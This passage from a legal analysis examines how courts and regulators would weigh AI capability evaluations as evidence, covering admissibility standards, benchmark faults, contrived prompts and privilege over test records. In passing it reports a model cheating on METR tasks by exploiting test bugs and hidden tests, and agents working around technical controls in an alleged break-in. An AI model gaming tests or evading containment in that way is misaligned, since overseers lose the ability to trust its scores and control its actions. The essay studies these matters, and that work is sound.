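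A claimant could cite *Trombetta* to support admitting a test of a model that the developer has retired, but it was a criminal case about the government's constitutional duties. The comparison is also weaker on reliability, because California had approved the breath-testing machine and required regular calibration, whereas nobody certifies an AI test harness. The lawyers would therefore need the transcripts, settings and scoring rules to challenge an AI test as the drivers in *Trombetta* could challenge the machine.

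A blanket rule against unrepeatable results would also let a developer make a result indicating a dangerous capability inadmissible by deleting the model version that produced it, because the developer decides how long to keep each version. Courts would do better to admit unrepeatable results and decide how much less weight to give them based on why nobody can repeat them and what other evidence can confirm them.

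Some successes can be verified without running the model again. If a transcript contains a working exploit, an expert can run that code against the same version of the target software, even if the developer has retired the model, and the logs can connect the code to the model. A failed attack leaves nothing comparable to run. If a developer relies on a rule-out result from a model it has since deleted, the court has to depend on the transcripts and the number of attempts. A rule-out result therefore loses more weight than a verified success when the test cannot be repeated.

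The reason for the deletion also matters, because the rules on lost evidence apply to a model's weights as they do to any other electronic file. Deleting the weights a week after a serious incident could lead to sanctions, but deleting them on schedule long before any dispute normally wouldn't. Saving one copy of a model is much cheaper than keeping it available to customers, so a developer couldn't easily argue that preservation was too burdensome.

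Claimants have to keep their evidence too. An expert who fine-tunes a model and gets a much higher score should save the fine-tuned model, the training examples and the test harness. Without them, the developer can't find out whether the expert revealed an ability the model already had or trained it to have a new one, and the judge would have good reason to discount the result heavily.

Exclusion makes more sense when someone could allow a replication but refuses. If a federal judge orders a developer to let the other side's expert re-run a test and the developer disobeys, Rule 37 lets the judge bar the developer from using that test as evidence. A claimant who disobeyed a similar order by withholding a modified model would face the same risk.

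The standard could be stricter where the developer must prove that its model is safe, as in the safety cases that Buhl and colleagues describe. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* proposes legal presumptions about the unpredictability of AI behavior, and lists independently verifiable data and code among the grounds for rebutting them. Under either approach, a developer that offered only a score would fail to make its case, even if the score were correct.

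Whether the state can repeat OpenAI's tests may become an issue in the company's defense in California. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, based on tests it ran after the attack. If it saved the model versions, safeguards and simulated network from those tests, the state can ask to rerun the tests. If it didn't, the state's expert can only re-score whatever transcripts remain, and OpenAI will have to persuade the court with those.

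## How courts treat scientific disagreement about an evaluation

Two qualified experts can read the same evaluation record and disagree about what the model can do. The court must then decide whether each expert may testify, how much weight the result deserves, and who loses if the scientific question is still open when the trial ends. Different rules govern each decision. A jury may hear an expert and still reject her opinion, and a regulator can sometimes act on evidence that would be too weak for a private claimant to win her case.

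### Whether the expert may testify

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 lets a qualified expert give an opinion if it will help the judge or jury, rests on enough facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the party calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, reports that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, meaning how much the testimony should count rather than whether to admit it. An expert who can't explain the token budget behind a score now risks exclusion as well as a difficult cross-examination.

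Judges assess reliability with a flexible list of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether specialists accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's screening role to experts who rely on experience, so a judge would also screen testimony from a veteran hacker with no degree.

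California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, the Associated Press reported, so state law governs expert testimony. The California Supreme Court set out the main test in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, sued the university for breaking a contract to run a clinical trial. Sargon's expert estimated the company's lost profits by comparing it with the industry's leaders, although it had about 0.5% of the world market. The trial judge excluded the estimate, and the state Supreme Court upheld that decision.

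In *Sargon*, the California Supreme Court held that a judge should exclude an expert opinion if it relies on material that an expert can't reasonably use, gives reasons that the material doesn't support, or is speculative. An opinion that compared Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score in OpenAI's adapter with Sol's score in the Standard harness could be excluded, because the two scores aren't reasonably comparable. But the court warned that a trial judge "does not resolve scientific controversies", so if two competent testers disagree about which harness was better, both should normally testify.

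*Sargon* left in place a stricter California rule that new scientific techniques must be generally accepted among specialists. Courts mostly limit this rule to techniques that a jury might wrongly believe give definitive answers. The rule could easily cover a program said to detect sandbagging from a model's internal calculations, but it probably would not cover an exploit that an expert can run and explain.

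Excluding evidence may matter less in the state's case than in an injury suit. California judges try unfair-competition claims without a jury, even when the state seeks penalties, and a judge also tried the lead-paint nuisance case. A judge sitting alone can hear doubtful evidence and then give it little weight.

English civil courts rarely use juries, so a judge usually decides between opposing experts. Parties need the court's permission to call an expert, whose duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that is paying. The judge can order the experts to meet and list where they agree and disagree, which might narrow a dispute over an evaluation to a single test setting. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case, the UK Supreme Court asked whether a reliable body of knowledge supported the expert's opinion and warned that bare assertion carries little weight. In *TUI v Griffiths*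 (2023), about a holidaymaker's stomach illness, the same court held that a party generally can't leave an expert unquestioned and then attack her report in closing argument, so a developer that doubts the opposing expert generally has to challenge her earlier.

American law is less clear when a party offers an AI's output without an expert. Under a proposed federal Rule 707, the output would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards if it would be expert opinion from a human. An AI grader's verdict that an answer would help someone make a weapon would probably count as expert opinion, but a log of the commands a model issued contains no opinion because it only records acts. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules redrafted the proposal so that the party would ordinarily need an expert, but did not send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports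 that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

### A cyber evaluation under the Daubert factors

Suppose a claimant's expert wants to rely on OpenAI's browser test to say that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software.

**Testing.** Anyone with the model and the software can test this claim, and another expert can check the exploit without the model. The claim that Astra poses a catastrophic risk is much harder to test because the risk also depends on attackers, safeguards and luck. A judge could allow the first opinion and exclude the second.

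**Error rate.** False alarms should be rare if an expert has confirmed that the exploit works and uses the intended flaw. Nobody knows how often such tests miss a capability, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Forensic science has faced a similar problem. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts how Eric Lander, who co-chaired a project on forensic testimony for a presidential science council, asked for standards to ensure that such testimony was valid and not overstated. Researchers can measure a fingerprint examiner's error rate by giving her prints whose source they know. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing password-locked models, but the resulting error rates may not apply to ordinary models.

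UK AISI has a written protocol for elicitation, and the EU's Code of Practice sets minimum conditions for tests, but nobody certifies test harnesses. The expert would do best to show that the testers fixed their scoring rules in advance and followed them.

Developers generally publish system cards without peer review. *Daubert* didn't require publication in a journal, since some sound work is too new or too specialized to interest one. Separate tests by a contractor or a government institute provide some of the same scrutiny. When *Daubert* went back to the federal appeals court in 1995, the judges treated research that predated the lawsuit as more trustworthy than research done for it. That favors a developer's routine tests over a test harness that an expert built for the claimant.

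Nearly all specialists would accept a working exploit written by a model as proof that the model can write one, but they disagree on how many failed attempts show that it can't.

A judge would probably admit this expert's opinion. The developer's expert would have more trouble getting the court to admit an opinion that an earlier model lacked the capability, because the method for proving inability is disputed and its error rate is unknown. She could avoid most of that trouble by testifying only that the model failed under the conditions tested.

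### The gap between a score and an attack

An expert can draw too strong a conclusion from a sound study. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), reproduced by FindLaw, concerned Robert Joiner, an electrician who blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals in the transformers he repaired. He had also smoked for about eight years. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed a different kind of cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs.

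The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude the experts' opinions. Joiner's side had defended animal studies in general without explaining how the results in these mice applied to an adult electrician. The Court reasoned that there may be "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". *Sargon* quotes that passage, so litigants can make the same argument in California.

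An expert would leave the same kind of gap by testifying that Astra could have broken into a particular bank because it scored 100% on ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw to exploit. A real attacker would have to find one, get the exploit onto an employee's computer, escape the browser's sandbox, cross the bank's network and avoid its security staff. Astra had much more help than the attacker would, just as the mice received a much larger dose than Joiner did.

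The expert could narrow the gap with tests of the other steps. OpenAI's browser test covers finding the flaw, and AISI's simulations cover moving through a network. If three steps had success rates of 60%, 50% and 30%, multiplying them would give 9% for the whole attack, but that figure would be right only if each rate still held at the bank after the model had completed the earlier steps.

Courts differ on how much support several imperfect studies can together give an expert's opinion. In *Joiner*, the Supreme Court criticized the human studies one at a time, but in *Milward v. Acuity* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed an expert to combine several lines of evidence that benzene could cause a rare leukemia. A claimant relying on a benchmark, a simulation and a contractor's report would prefer *Milward*'s approach. Her expert would still have to explain why the three don't share the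 same weaknesses, because three tests with the same broken harness provide little more support than one.

The claimant should also give the court the underlying material. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in part in *Joiner*, noted that the experts had cited work by at least thirteen researchers but that only one of the studies was in the record. A system card that summarizes twelve tests could likewise leave a judge without the records of most of those tests.

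According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites recent OpenAI research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This finding supports the state's claim of a continuing danger, but it doesn't show that OpenAI supervised its agents badly in July. To prove that, the state needs the alerts and staffing records from that month.

Appeals courts mostly defer to the trial judge on whether to admit expert testimony, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same evaluation and both be upheld. Justice Stephen Breyer suggested in *Joiner* that judges make more use of pretrial hearings, special masters and specially trained law clerks. Both federal and California courts can also appoint their own expert. In an AI case, it might be hard to find one who has never worked for a developer or depended on a developer's permission to test its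 models.

### Three estimates for one model

Once a court allows both experts to testify, the dispute is about how much weight their testimony deserves. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differ greatly depending on how METR scores cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What the estimate measures |
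|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Work done within the rules |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Work on the attempts that remain, with no data for several long tasks |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Reaching the required result by any means |

A lawyer who quoted only the last figure would give a very different impression of the model from one who quoted only the first. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The first two intervals overlap between 13 and 40 hours, but a court shouldn't adopt that range as a compromise, because both estimates come largely from the same attempts.

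Which attempts matter should depend on the legal question. If a claimant alleges that Sol could do long software projects unaided, attempts that used stolen answers should count as failures, because a real project has no answer key. If she alleges that Sol was likely to break out of its assigned task, the cheating is evidence for her claim. In one case, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, which may be better evidence of its hacking ability than its score on the task.

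METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. A developer could fairly ask whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the cheating.

Experts can disagree about an estimate and still agree on the conclusion that matters to the case. METR doesn't trust any of the three estimates, yet it concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A judge could give that conclusion considerable weight while asking how much of it depends on OpenAI's figures.

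### A test with faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 real software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

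In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details the model had no way of knowing. For instance, one test required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the model hadn't been asked to write.

OpenAI chose to examine problems its model had trouble with, so an expert would be wrong to tell a jury that most of the benchmark was faulty. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just above the 80.9% that the best models had reached. A developer might have taken the flattening scores as a sign that progress had slowed when the cause could have been this limit of the test.

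The audit also found errors that could overstate a model's ability. GPT-5.2 passed 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and it recalled the software's release notes in its reasoning on one of them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the problems or their published solutions, apparently because they had seen them in training.

A lawyer needs to know whether each fault raises or lowers the score. Tests that reject correct answers lower it, which makes a high score stronger evidence of a dangerous capability and makes a result that rules the capability out less reliable. Memorized answers raise the score and have the opposite effect. Showing that a benchmark has faults helps the developer only if those faults could have produced the result the claimant relies on.

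### When a developer attacks a test it relied on

OpenAI had used SWE-bench Verified in its model releases for about eighteen months and considered tracking software engineering ability an important part of its Preparedness Framework. If a claimant cited one of those scores, OpenAI could still argue that the benchmark was faulty. Judicial estoppel, which stops a party from reversing a position that won it an earlier case, generally doesn't apply to statements in a blog post or system card. But the claimant could use those statements to attack OpenAI's credibility.

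The timing of a developer's objections to a benchmark matters a great deal. OpenAI published its audit, explained its method and stopped reporting the score, and the faults it found affect flattering and unflattering results alike. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of that benchmark after the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A company with that history can plausibly say it changed its mind because the evidence changed. A developer that discovered a benchmark's faults only after a claimant cited it would find that much harder to argue, especially if its marketing still used the score.

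Under *Kumho*, experts must bring to court the "same level of intellectual rigor" that they use in their ordinary work. If a developer's test engineer uses a benchmark every month to decide which models are safe to release, and then testifies that no competent person would trust it, the judge may doubt that the engineer is applying the same standard in court.

Discrediting a test in court can also hurt the developer. Suppose its system card cited a low score to reassure the public, and a claimant cites a high score from the same test as proof of danger. If the developer convinces the court that the test is worthless, it can no longer rely on the low score either. It may also have to explain whether it knew about the test's faults when it published the card, which could lead to a claim under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

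OpenAI may face a version of this problem in California. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can work around technical controls unless they have proper safeguards. OpenAI could still argue in court that the evaluation was unusual and is weak evidence about its public products, but it would have a harder time arguing that the attack reveals little about what its agents can do.

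### Results drawn out by deliberate prompting

Developers often object that a tester got a dangerous answer only by contriving the prompt. Courts have dealt with a similar objection in copyright cases, where publishers and artists prompt a model until it reproduces their work.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 on the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had obtained the lyrics by simply asking ChatGPT for them. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The court held OpenAI responsible because such simple prompts hadn't determined the content. It also didn't believe the model could have matched the lyrics by coincidence. The ruling was open to appeal.

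A claimant could make a similar argument if a plain question produced a working exploit. The analogy is inexact because a court can compare lyrics word for word but needs an expert to judge whether biological instructions would work.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided by England's High Court the same month, Getty showed that Stability's image generator sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks. Stability objected that the prompts were contrived, since some closely followed the captions of Getty's own pictures. The judge considered what real users in Britain would have encountered. She found limited trademark infringement involving earlier versions of the model, but rejected the claim about later ones because there was no evidence that any British user had generated a watermark with them. By that reasoning, a claimant with a laboratory result showing that a model can produce a harmful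 output may still need evidence that the output reaches people.

The New York Times attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles to its 2023 complaint against OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that getting these results had taken tens of thousands of attempts with deceptive prompts. In April 2025, the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead. The news publishers later sought 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, partly to rebut the accusation that they had manufactured their evidence, and the court ordered OpenAI to produce them. Usage logs can answer this objection far better than more prompting, because they show what people asked when they weren't gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

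OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also used prompts designed to draw out memorized solutions. GPT-5 questioned each model for up to 15 turns, varying its approach, and one prompt described the exercise as a memory game. OpenAI treated the results as proof that the models had seen the answers in training. That is consistent with its criticism of the Times if the question is how often ordinary users see copied text, but it also shows that contrived prompts can prove what a model contains. In the strongest examples, a second AI checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much of the answer. A claimant's expert should have her prompts checked in the same way, to show that they didn't supply the dangerous details.

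The objection that prompts were contrived is weaker in a misuse case than in a copyright case. OpenAI could say that normal people don't use ChatGPT to extract old newspaper articles, but an attacker may try thousands of prompts. The number of attempts still affects the risk, because a developer can detect and block an account that keeps trying. It also affects the fairness of the evidence. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California let a group of authors keep their lawyers' unsuccessful prompts private, ordering disclosure only for the examples in their complaint. But an expert who testifies in federal court normally has to disclose the data she considered, so she would have trouble presenting three successful prompts without disclosing the 10,000 that failed.

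### Who loses when the science stays unsettled

A private claimant loses if the experts on each side are equally convincing, but a regulator deciding how to prevent future harm often doesn't have to resolve the scientific disagreement first.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency order to reduce the lead in gasoline. The law let the agency act if an additive's emissions "will endanger" public health. Nobody could say exactly how much lead in people's blood came from cars. A federal appeals court upheld the order, reasoning that danger means a significant risk of harm and that the agency could draw conclusions from several incomplete studies. An AI regulator with similar powers could use several imperfect evaluations to justify requiring safeguards.

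The analogy to leaded gasoline has two weaknesses. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and the dispute was about how much of people's exposure came from gasoline, whereas experts disagree about whether the worst AI harms could happen at all. The EPA also had a statutory duty to prevent danger, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them.

Judicial deference can also protect an agency's optimistic assumptions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. Environmental groups objected that this was far too optimistic. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency that accepted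 a developer's finding that a model lacked a dangerous capability could therefore expect the same deference as one that rejected it. But the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, and an agency that simply repeated a developer's conclusion would be harder to defend.

In 2024, the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. An agency may now have to persuade a judge that "significant risk" in its statute covers a model's unreleased capabilities. But judges still largely defer to agencies' reasonable technical findings, such as whether a test brought out the model's full ability.

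In the Benzene case (1980), the Supreme Court struck down an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Under the leading opinion, the agency first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk. In the opinion's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. The agency could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

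An AI regulator under such a statute would have to turn a score into an estimate of risk. With the invented figures used earlier for Judge Hand's formula, the risk of a serious loss would be about 3 in 1,000 after a positive test and 1 in 8,000 after a negative result from a strong test. A real regulator would need expert support for its figures, and would lack the kind of data that benzene researchers had on exposed workers who had fallen ill.

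The EU takes a more openly precautionary approach. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a company challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed. The EU feared that bacteria would become resistant to related drugs that people need. Its own scientific committee had concluded that the evidence didn't justify a ban, but the EU's Court of First Instance upheld it. The court held that the authorities could act before scientists had proved how serious a risk was, though not on a purely hypothetical risk. They could also reject the committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

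Under the same approach, the European Commission could restrict a model after a worrying evaluation even if its scientific panel disagreed. It would need a proper assessment, and the possibility that someone may find a better prompt would probably be too hypothetical by itself. Precaution can justify requiring a new safeguard without proof that the developer broke a rule, but the Commission would have less freedom when fining a developer for a past violation. EU judges can review AI Act fines in full and cancel or change them, and in competition cases they give companies the benefit of any doubt about the violation.

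California's attorney general gets no special deference when he sues, because the court finds the facts for itself. But he has an advantage over a private claimant if he asks for an injunction before trial. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a statute authorizes a public body to seek an injunction and the body has enough evidence of a violation to be reasonably likely to win, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

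### Warnings without statistical significance

A developer may argue that it had no reason to act on a result that could easily have been due to chance. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx made Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of its sales. Doctors had told Matrixx that some users had lost their sense of smell, but the company publicly called reports of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". Investors sued for securities fraud. Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, so investors had no need to know about them.

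The Court unanimously rejected the argument that evidence must be statistically significant to matter to investors. Doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that isn't, so a reasonable investor might care about it too. But the Court didn't require companies to disclose every complaint. Investors had to show more than that some complaints existed, and the complaints' source, content and context mattered.

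The difference between an older model's three successes in ten runs and a newer model's six in ten isn't statistically significant, but after *Matrixx*, a developer would be unwise to ignore it for that reason. The six successes still happened, and if the transcripts show the newer model completing steps that the older one never reached, a careful developer would run more tests. A developer that publicly described the newer model as no more capable would be in the weakest position. A court could use the reasoning in *Matrixx* to decide whether that statement was materially misleading under SB 53, although "material" may have a slightly different meaning in a safety statute than in securities law.

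*Matrixx* gives a claimant much less help in proving that a model caused an injury. The Court decided only whether the investors' allegations were good enough for the case to continue, not whether Zicam harmed anyone's sense of smell. In *Joiner*, by contrast, the trial judge could discount a study of PCB workers partly because their higher rate of lung cancer deaths wasn't statistically significant. The same six successes might therefore prove that a developer had reason to investigate its model without proving that the model caused a particular attack.

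## Whether test records should be protected from use against the developer

A careful developer responds to a worrying result by running more tests, which create more evidence for anyone who later sues it. Developers therefore have a serious argument for keeping test records out of court. If candid test records can be used against them, developers will run fewer tests, write less down, or route the work through lawyers to keep the results secret. The public would be less safe, and claimants would lose the records they had hoped to use.

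California's case against OpenAI shows why a developer might worry about its records being used against it, since the state relies heavily on the company's own admissions about losing control of its agents. A competitor that never searched its logs would have had much less to admit. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law may lead companies to minimize their liability instead of the risk, for example by not investigating or documenting what their models might do.

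### How testing can raise a developer's expected costs

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. If it does, there is a 10% chance of an accident that costs other people $200 million. A $100,000 test would reliably find the capability, and $1 million of safeguards would then halve the chance of an accident. Testing the model, and adding safeguards if the test finds the capability, costs $300,000 on average and cuts the expected loss from $4 million to $2 million, so it is clearly worth doing.

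Testing and adding safeguards may not be financially worthwhile for the developer. Suppose that after an accident, victims win 20% of the time if there is no test record, because they struggle to prove that the developer should have known about the danger. If a test record contains a warning result, they win 60% of the time even though the developer added safeguards, because jurors decide that it knew of the danger and did too little. A developer that doesn't test then expects to pay $800,000 in damages. One that tests and adds safeguards expects to pay $1.2 million in damages plus the $300,000 cost of these precautions, which is $700,000 more in total.

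The table compares this with other legal rules, on the assumption that victims who can use the record win 90% of the time when a developer ignores a warning.

| Rule | No test | Test, add safeguards if needed | Test, ignore any warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims can use all records | $0.8m | $1.5m | $3.7m |
| Duty to test, with a $1 million fine | $1.8m | $1.5m | $3.7m |
| Adverse inference if there was no test | $2.4m | $1.5m | $3.7m |
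| Credit for acting on results | $0.8m | $0.7m | $3.7m |
| Strict liability | $4.0m | $2.3m | $4.1m |
| Courts exclude all test records | $0.8m | $0.7m | $0.9m |

A duty to test makes testing cheaper than skipping it only if the state catches more than 70% of the developers that skip it. The adverse inference lets victims of an untested model win 60% of the time. If the developer added safeguards, credit for acting on test results returns the victims' chance of winning to 20%. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident, so a test record can't increase what the developer owes.

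Excluding all test records also makes testing worthwhile but greatly weakens the incentive to act on a warning. Once the test has found the capability, safeguards would prevent an expected $10 million in losses. If no court will see the result, the developer saves money by ignoring it whenever the safeguards cost more than $2 million.

The example depends heavily on assuming that victims win 60% of the time against a developer that added safeguards. If they won less than 25% of the time, testing would already be cheaper, and negligence law is supposed to favor a defendant that took reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good risk-management records can reduce an operator's liability. But nuclear operators work under close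 government supervision, so they are much less free than AI developers to avoid creating records.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

Companies that suffer data breaches face a similar choice about what to write down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that investigators wrote reports in 75% of cases before a 2020 court ruling against the bank Capital One, and in at most 25% of cases since.

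Keeping findings and advice out of writing seems to have made companies less safe. Investigators said that spoken advice was hard to follow when it involved thousands of network addresses, and that technical staff had no document to show managers when asking them for money. Some lawyers kept recommendations out of reports because a client that adopted only three of nine would look negligent after the next breach. Several lawyers were least willing to request a report when the company's security had been especially poor, so the worst failures were often the least likely to be documented.

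Security assessments that companies commission before any breach are a closer match for dangerous-capability evaluations. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they toned down these assessments too, for instance by removing dramatic warnings. But most interviewees thought the risk of companies avoiding such testing was more theoretical than real, because the benefits of better security far outweighed the danger of creating a damaging document.

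If AI developers behave the same way, they will probably keep testing but write blander reports. Lawyers can't easily soften a transcript of thousands of commands, so proof of what the model did should survive better than testers' written objections. But the interviews can't establish how common these practices are. Some interviewees also suspected breach lawyers of exaggerating the importance of secrecy because it keeps them in charge.

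### Tests run through lawyers

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. A developer might therefore have its law firm hire the testers and receive their report, then claim both protections.

*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, a 2020 case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, shows how such a plan can fail. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate cyber incidents. After a 2019 breach affected about 106 million people, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work but report to the lawyers. About 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant received Mandiant's report.

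When customers sued Capital One, the court asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote its report, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without that prospect. Litigation was obviously likely, but Capital One couldn't show that the report would have been different, so it had to give the report to the customers. Its case was also weaker because it had paid Mandiant from business funds and only later relabeled some of the payments as legal expenses.

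Capital One objected that companies would now drop the investigators who knew their systems or hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The court replied that companies could use a different firm, team or scope of work. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) repeated these suggestions to clients the next day and also advised them to consider whether they needed a report at all.

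A pre-release evaluation is even harder to protect than Capital One's report. The developer usually runs it to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and it would need to do that even if nobody could sue. Schwarcz and colleagues describe how Premera, a health insurer, tried to withhold routine security audits done before a breach. The court refused because the audits were a normal part of running the business, even though lawyers supervised them. Arby's, a restaurant chain, had more success withholding the work of a consultant it had hired solely to help its lawyer assess whether it complied with payment-card rules.

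Privilege is stronger for an investigation after an incident. In October 2025, a federal appeals court overruled a trial judge who had ordered FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility involved in a bribery scandal, to produce material from its internal investigations (Heller, Ongun and Laroche, *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, 2025). DLA Piper's *Sixth Circuit protects privileged materials and work product from internal investigation* (2025) explains that the material stayed protected even though the company used the findings for business decisions. By that reasoning, if OpenAI's lawyers investigated why staff let the June run continue, OpenAI could probably withhold their analysis, but it couldn't withhold the June alert just by giving the lawyers a copy.

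Practicing lawyers have considered how to extend privilege to AI testing. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke recommend separating ordinary testing from tests that lawyers direct to find legal risks. When they wrote, no court had ruled on privilege for this kind of AI testing, but the retailer Target had successfully used a similar two-track approach after a data breach. None of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed used two tracks, mainly because they thought it too expensive and unnecessary. One believed it had worked for Target only because payment-card rules already required a separate investigation.

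The two-track approach also suits discrimination tests better than dangerous-capability tests. A lawyer might need a separate test to advise whether a hiring model breaks the law. But if two teams test whether the same model can write the same exploit, the developer will struggle to explain why one test was done for legal advice and the other for engineering.

Eichen and colleagues point out that even a valid privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a claimant can ask engineers under oath what they know about the model's abilities. Disclosing part of a protected report, or even a summary, may also force the developer to disclose related material, especially if it released only the favorable part. They therefore advise telling regulators and the public little or nothing about these tests. A large developer can't follow that advice for every dangerous-capability test, because SB 53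 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments.

Secrecy can also reduce safety. To preserve privilege, Eichen and colleagues propose sharing the results only with the smallest possible group of employees who need them. If that group leaves out the engineers responsible for containment, the developer may repeat a mistake it has already discovered.

California law governs attorney-client privilege in the state's suit against OpenAI. The state's courts decide whether the privilege applies by looking at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court protected a lawyer's entire opinion letter, including the facts in it, but noted that the other side could seek those facts elsewhere. The privilege does not apply if a client uses a lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud, which could include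 deceiving a regulator about a warning result.

### Candid reviews without a lawyer

Companies have also asked courts to protect their honest self-criticism, even when no lawyer was involved. Some federal courts have accepted this "self-critical analysis" privilege. In an early case, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a judge protected the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff reviewed patient care.

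*Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992) is much less helpful to AI developers. An injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee from before his accident. The federal appeals court for the western states didn't decide whether the privilege existed, but held that it wouldn't cover routine safety reviews in any case. The court explained that companies have good reason to do these reviews even if a court may later see them, above all to avoid the accidents that lead to lawsuits. A developer's regular pre-release tests serve the same purpose.

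California's courts cannot create a new privilege for test records, because section 911 of the state's Evidence Code leaves that to the legislature. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a company sued for discrimination wanted to withhold reviews of its own equal-opportunity record, and the appeals court rejected the privilege for this reason. OpenAI would therefore need a new statute to protect its test records, however persuasive its argument about candor.

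### When a developer improves safety after an accident

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence if the improvement would have made the earlier harm less likely. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code is similar. Without this protection, a company might leave a hazard in place to avoid seeming to admit fault.

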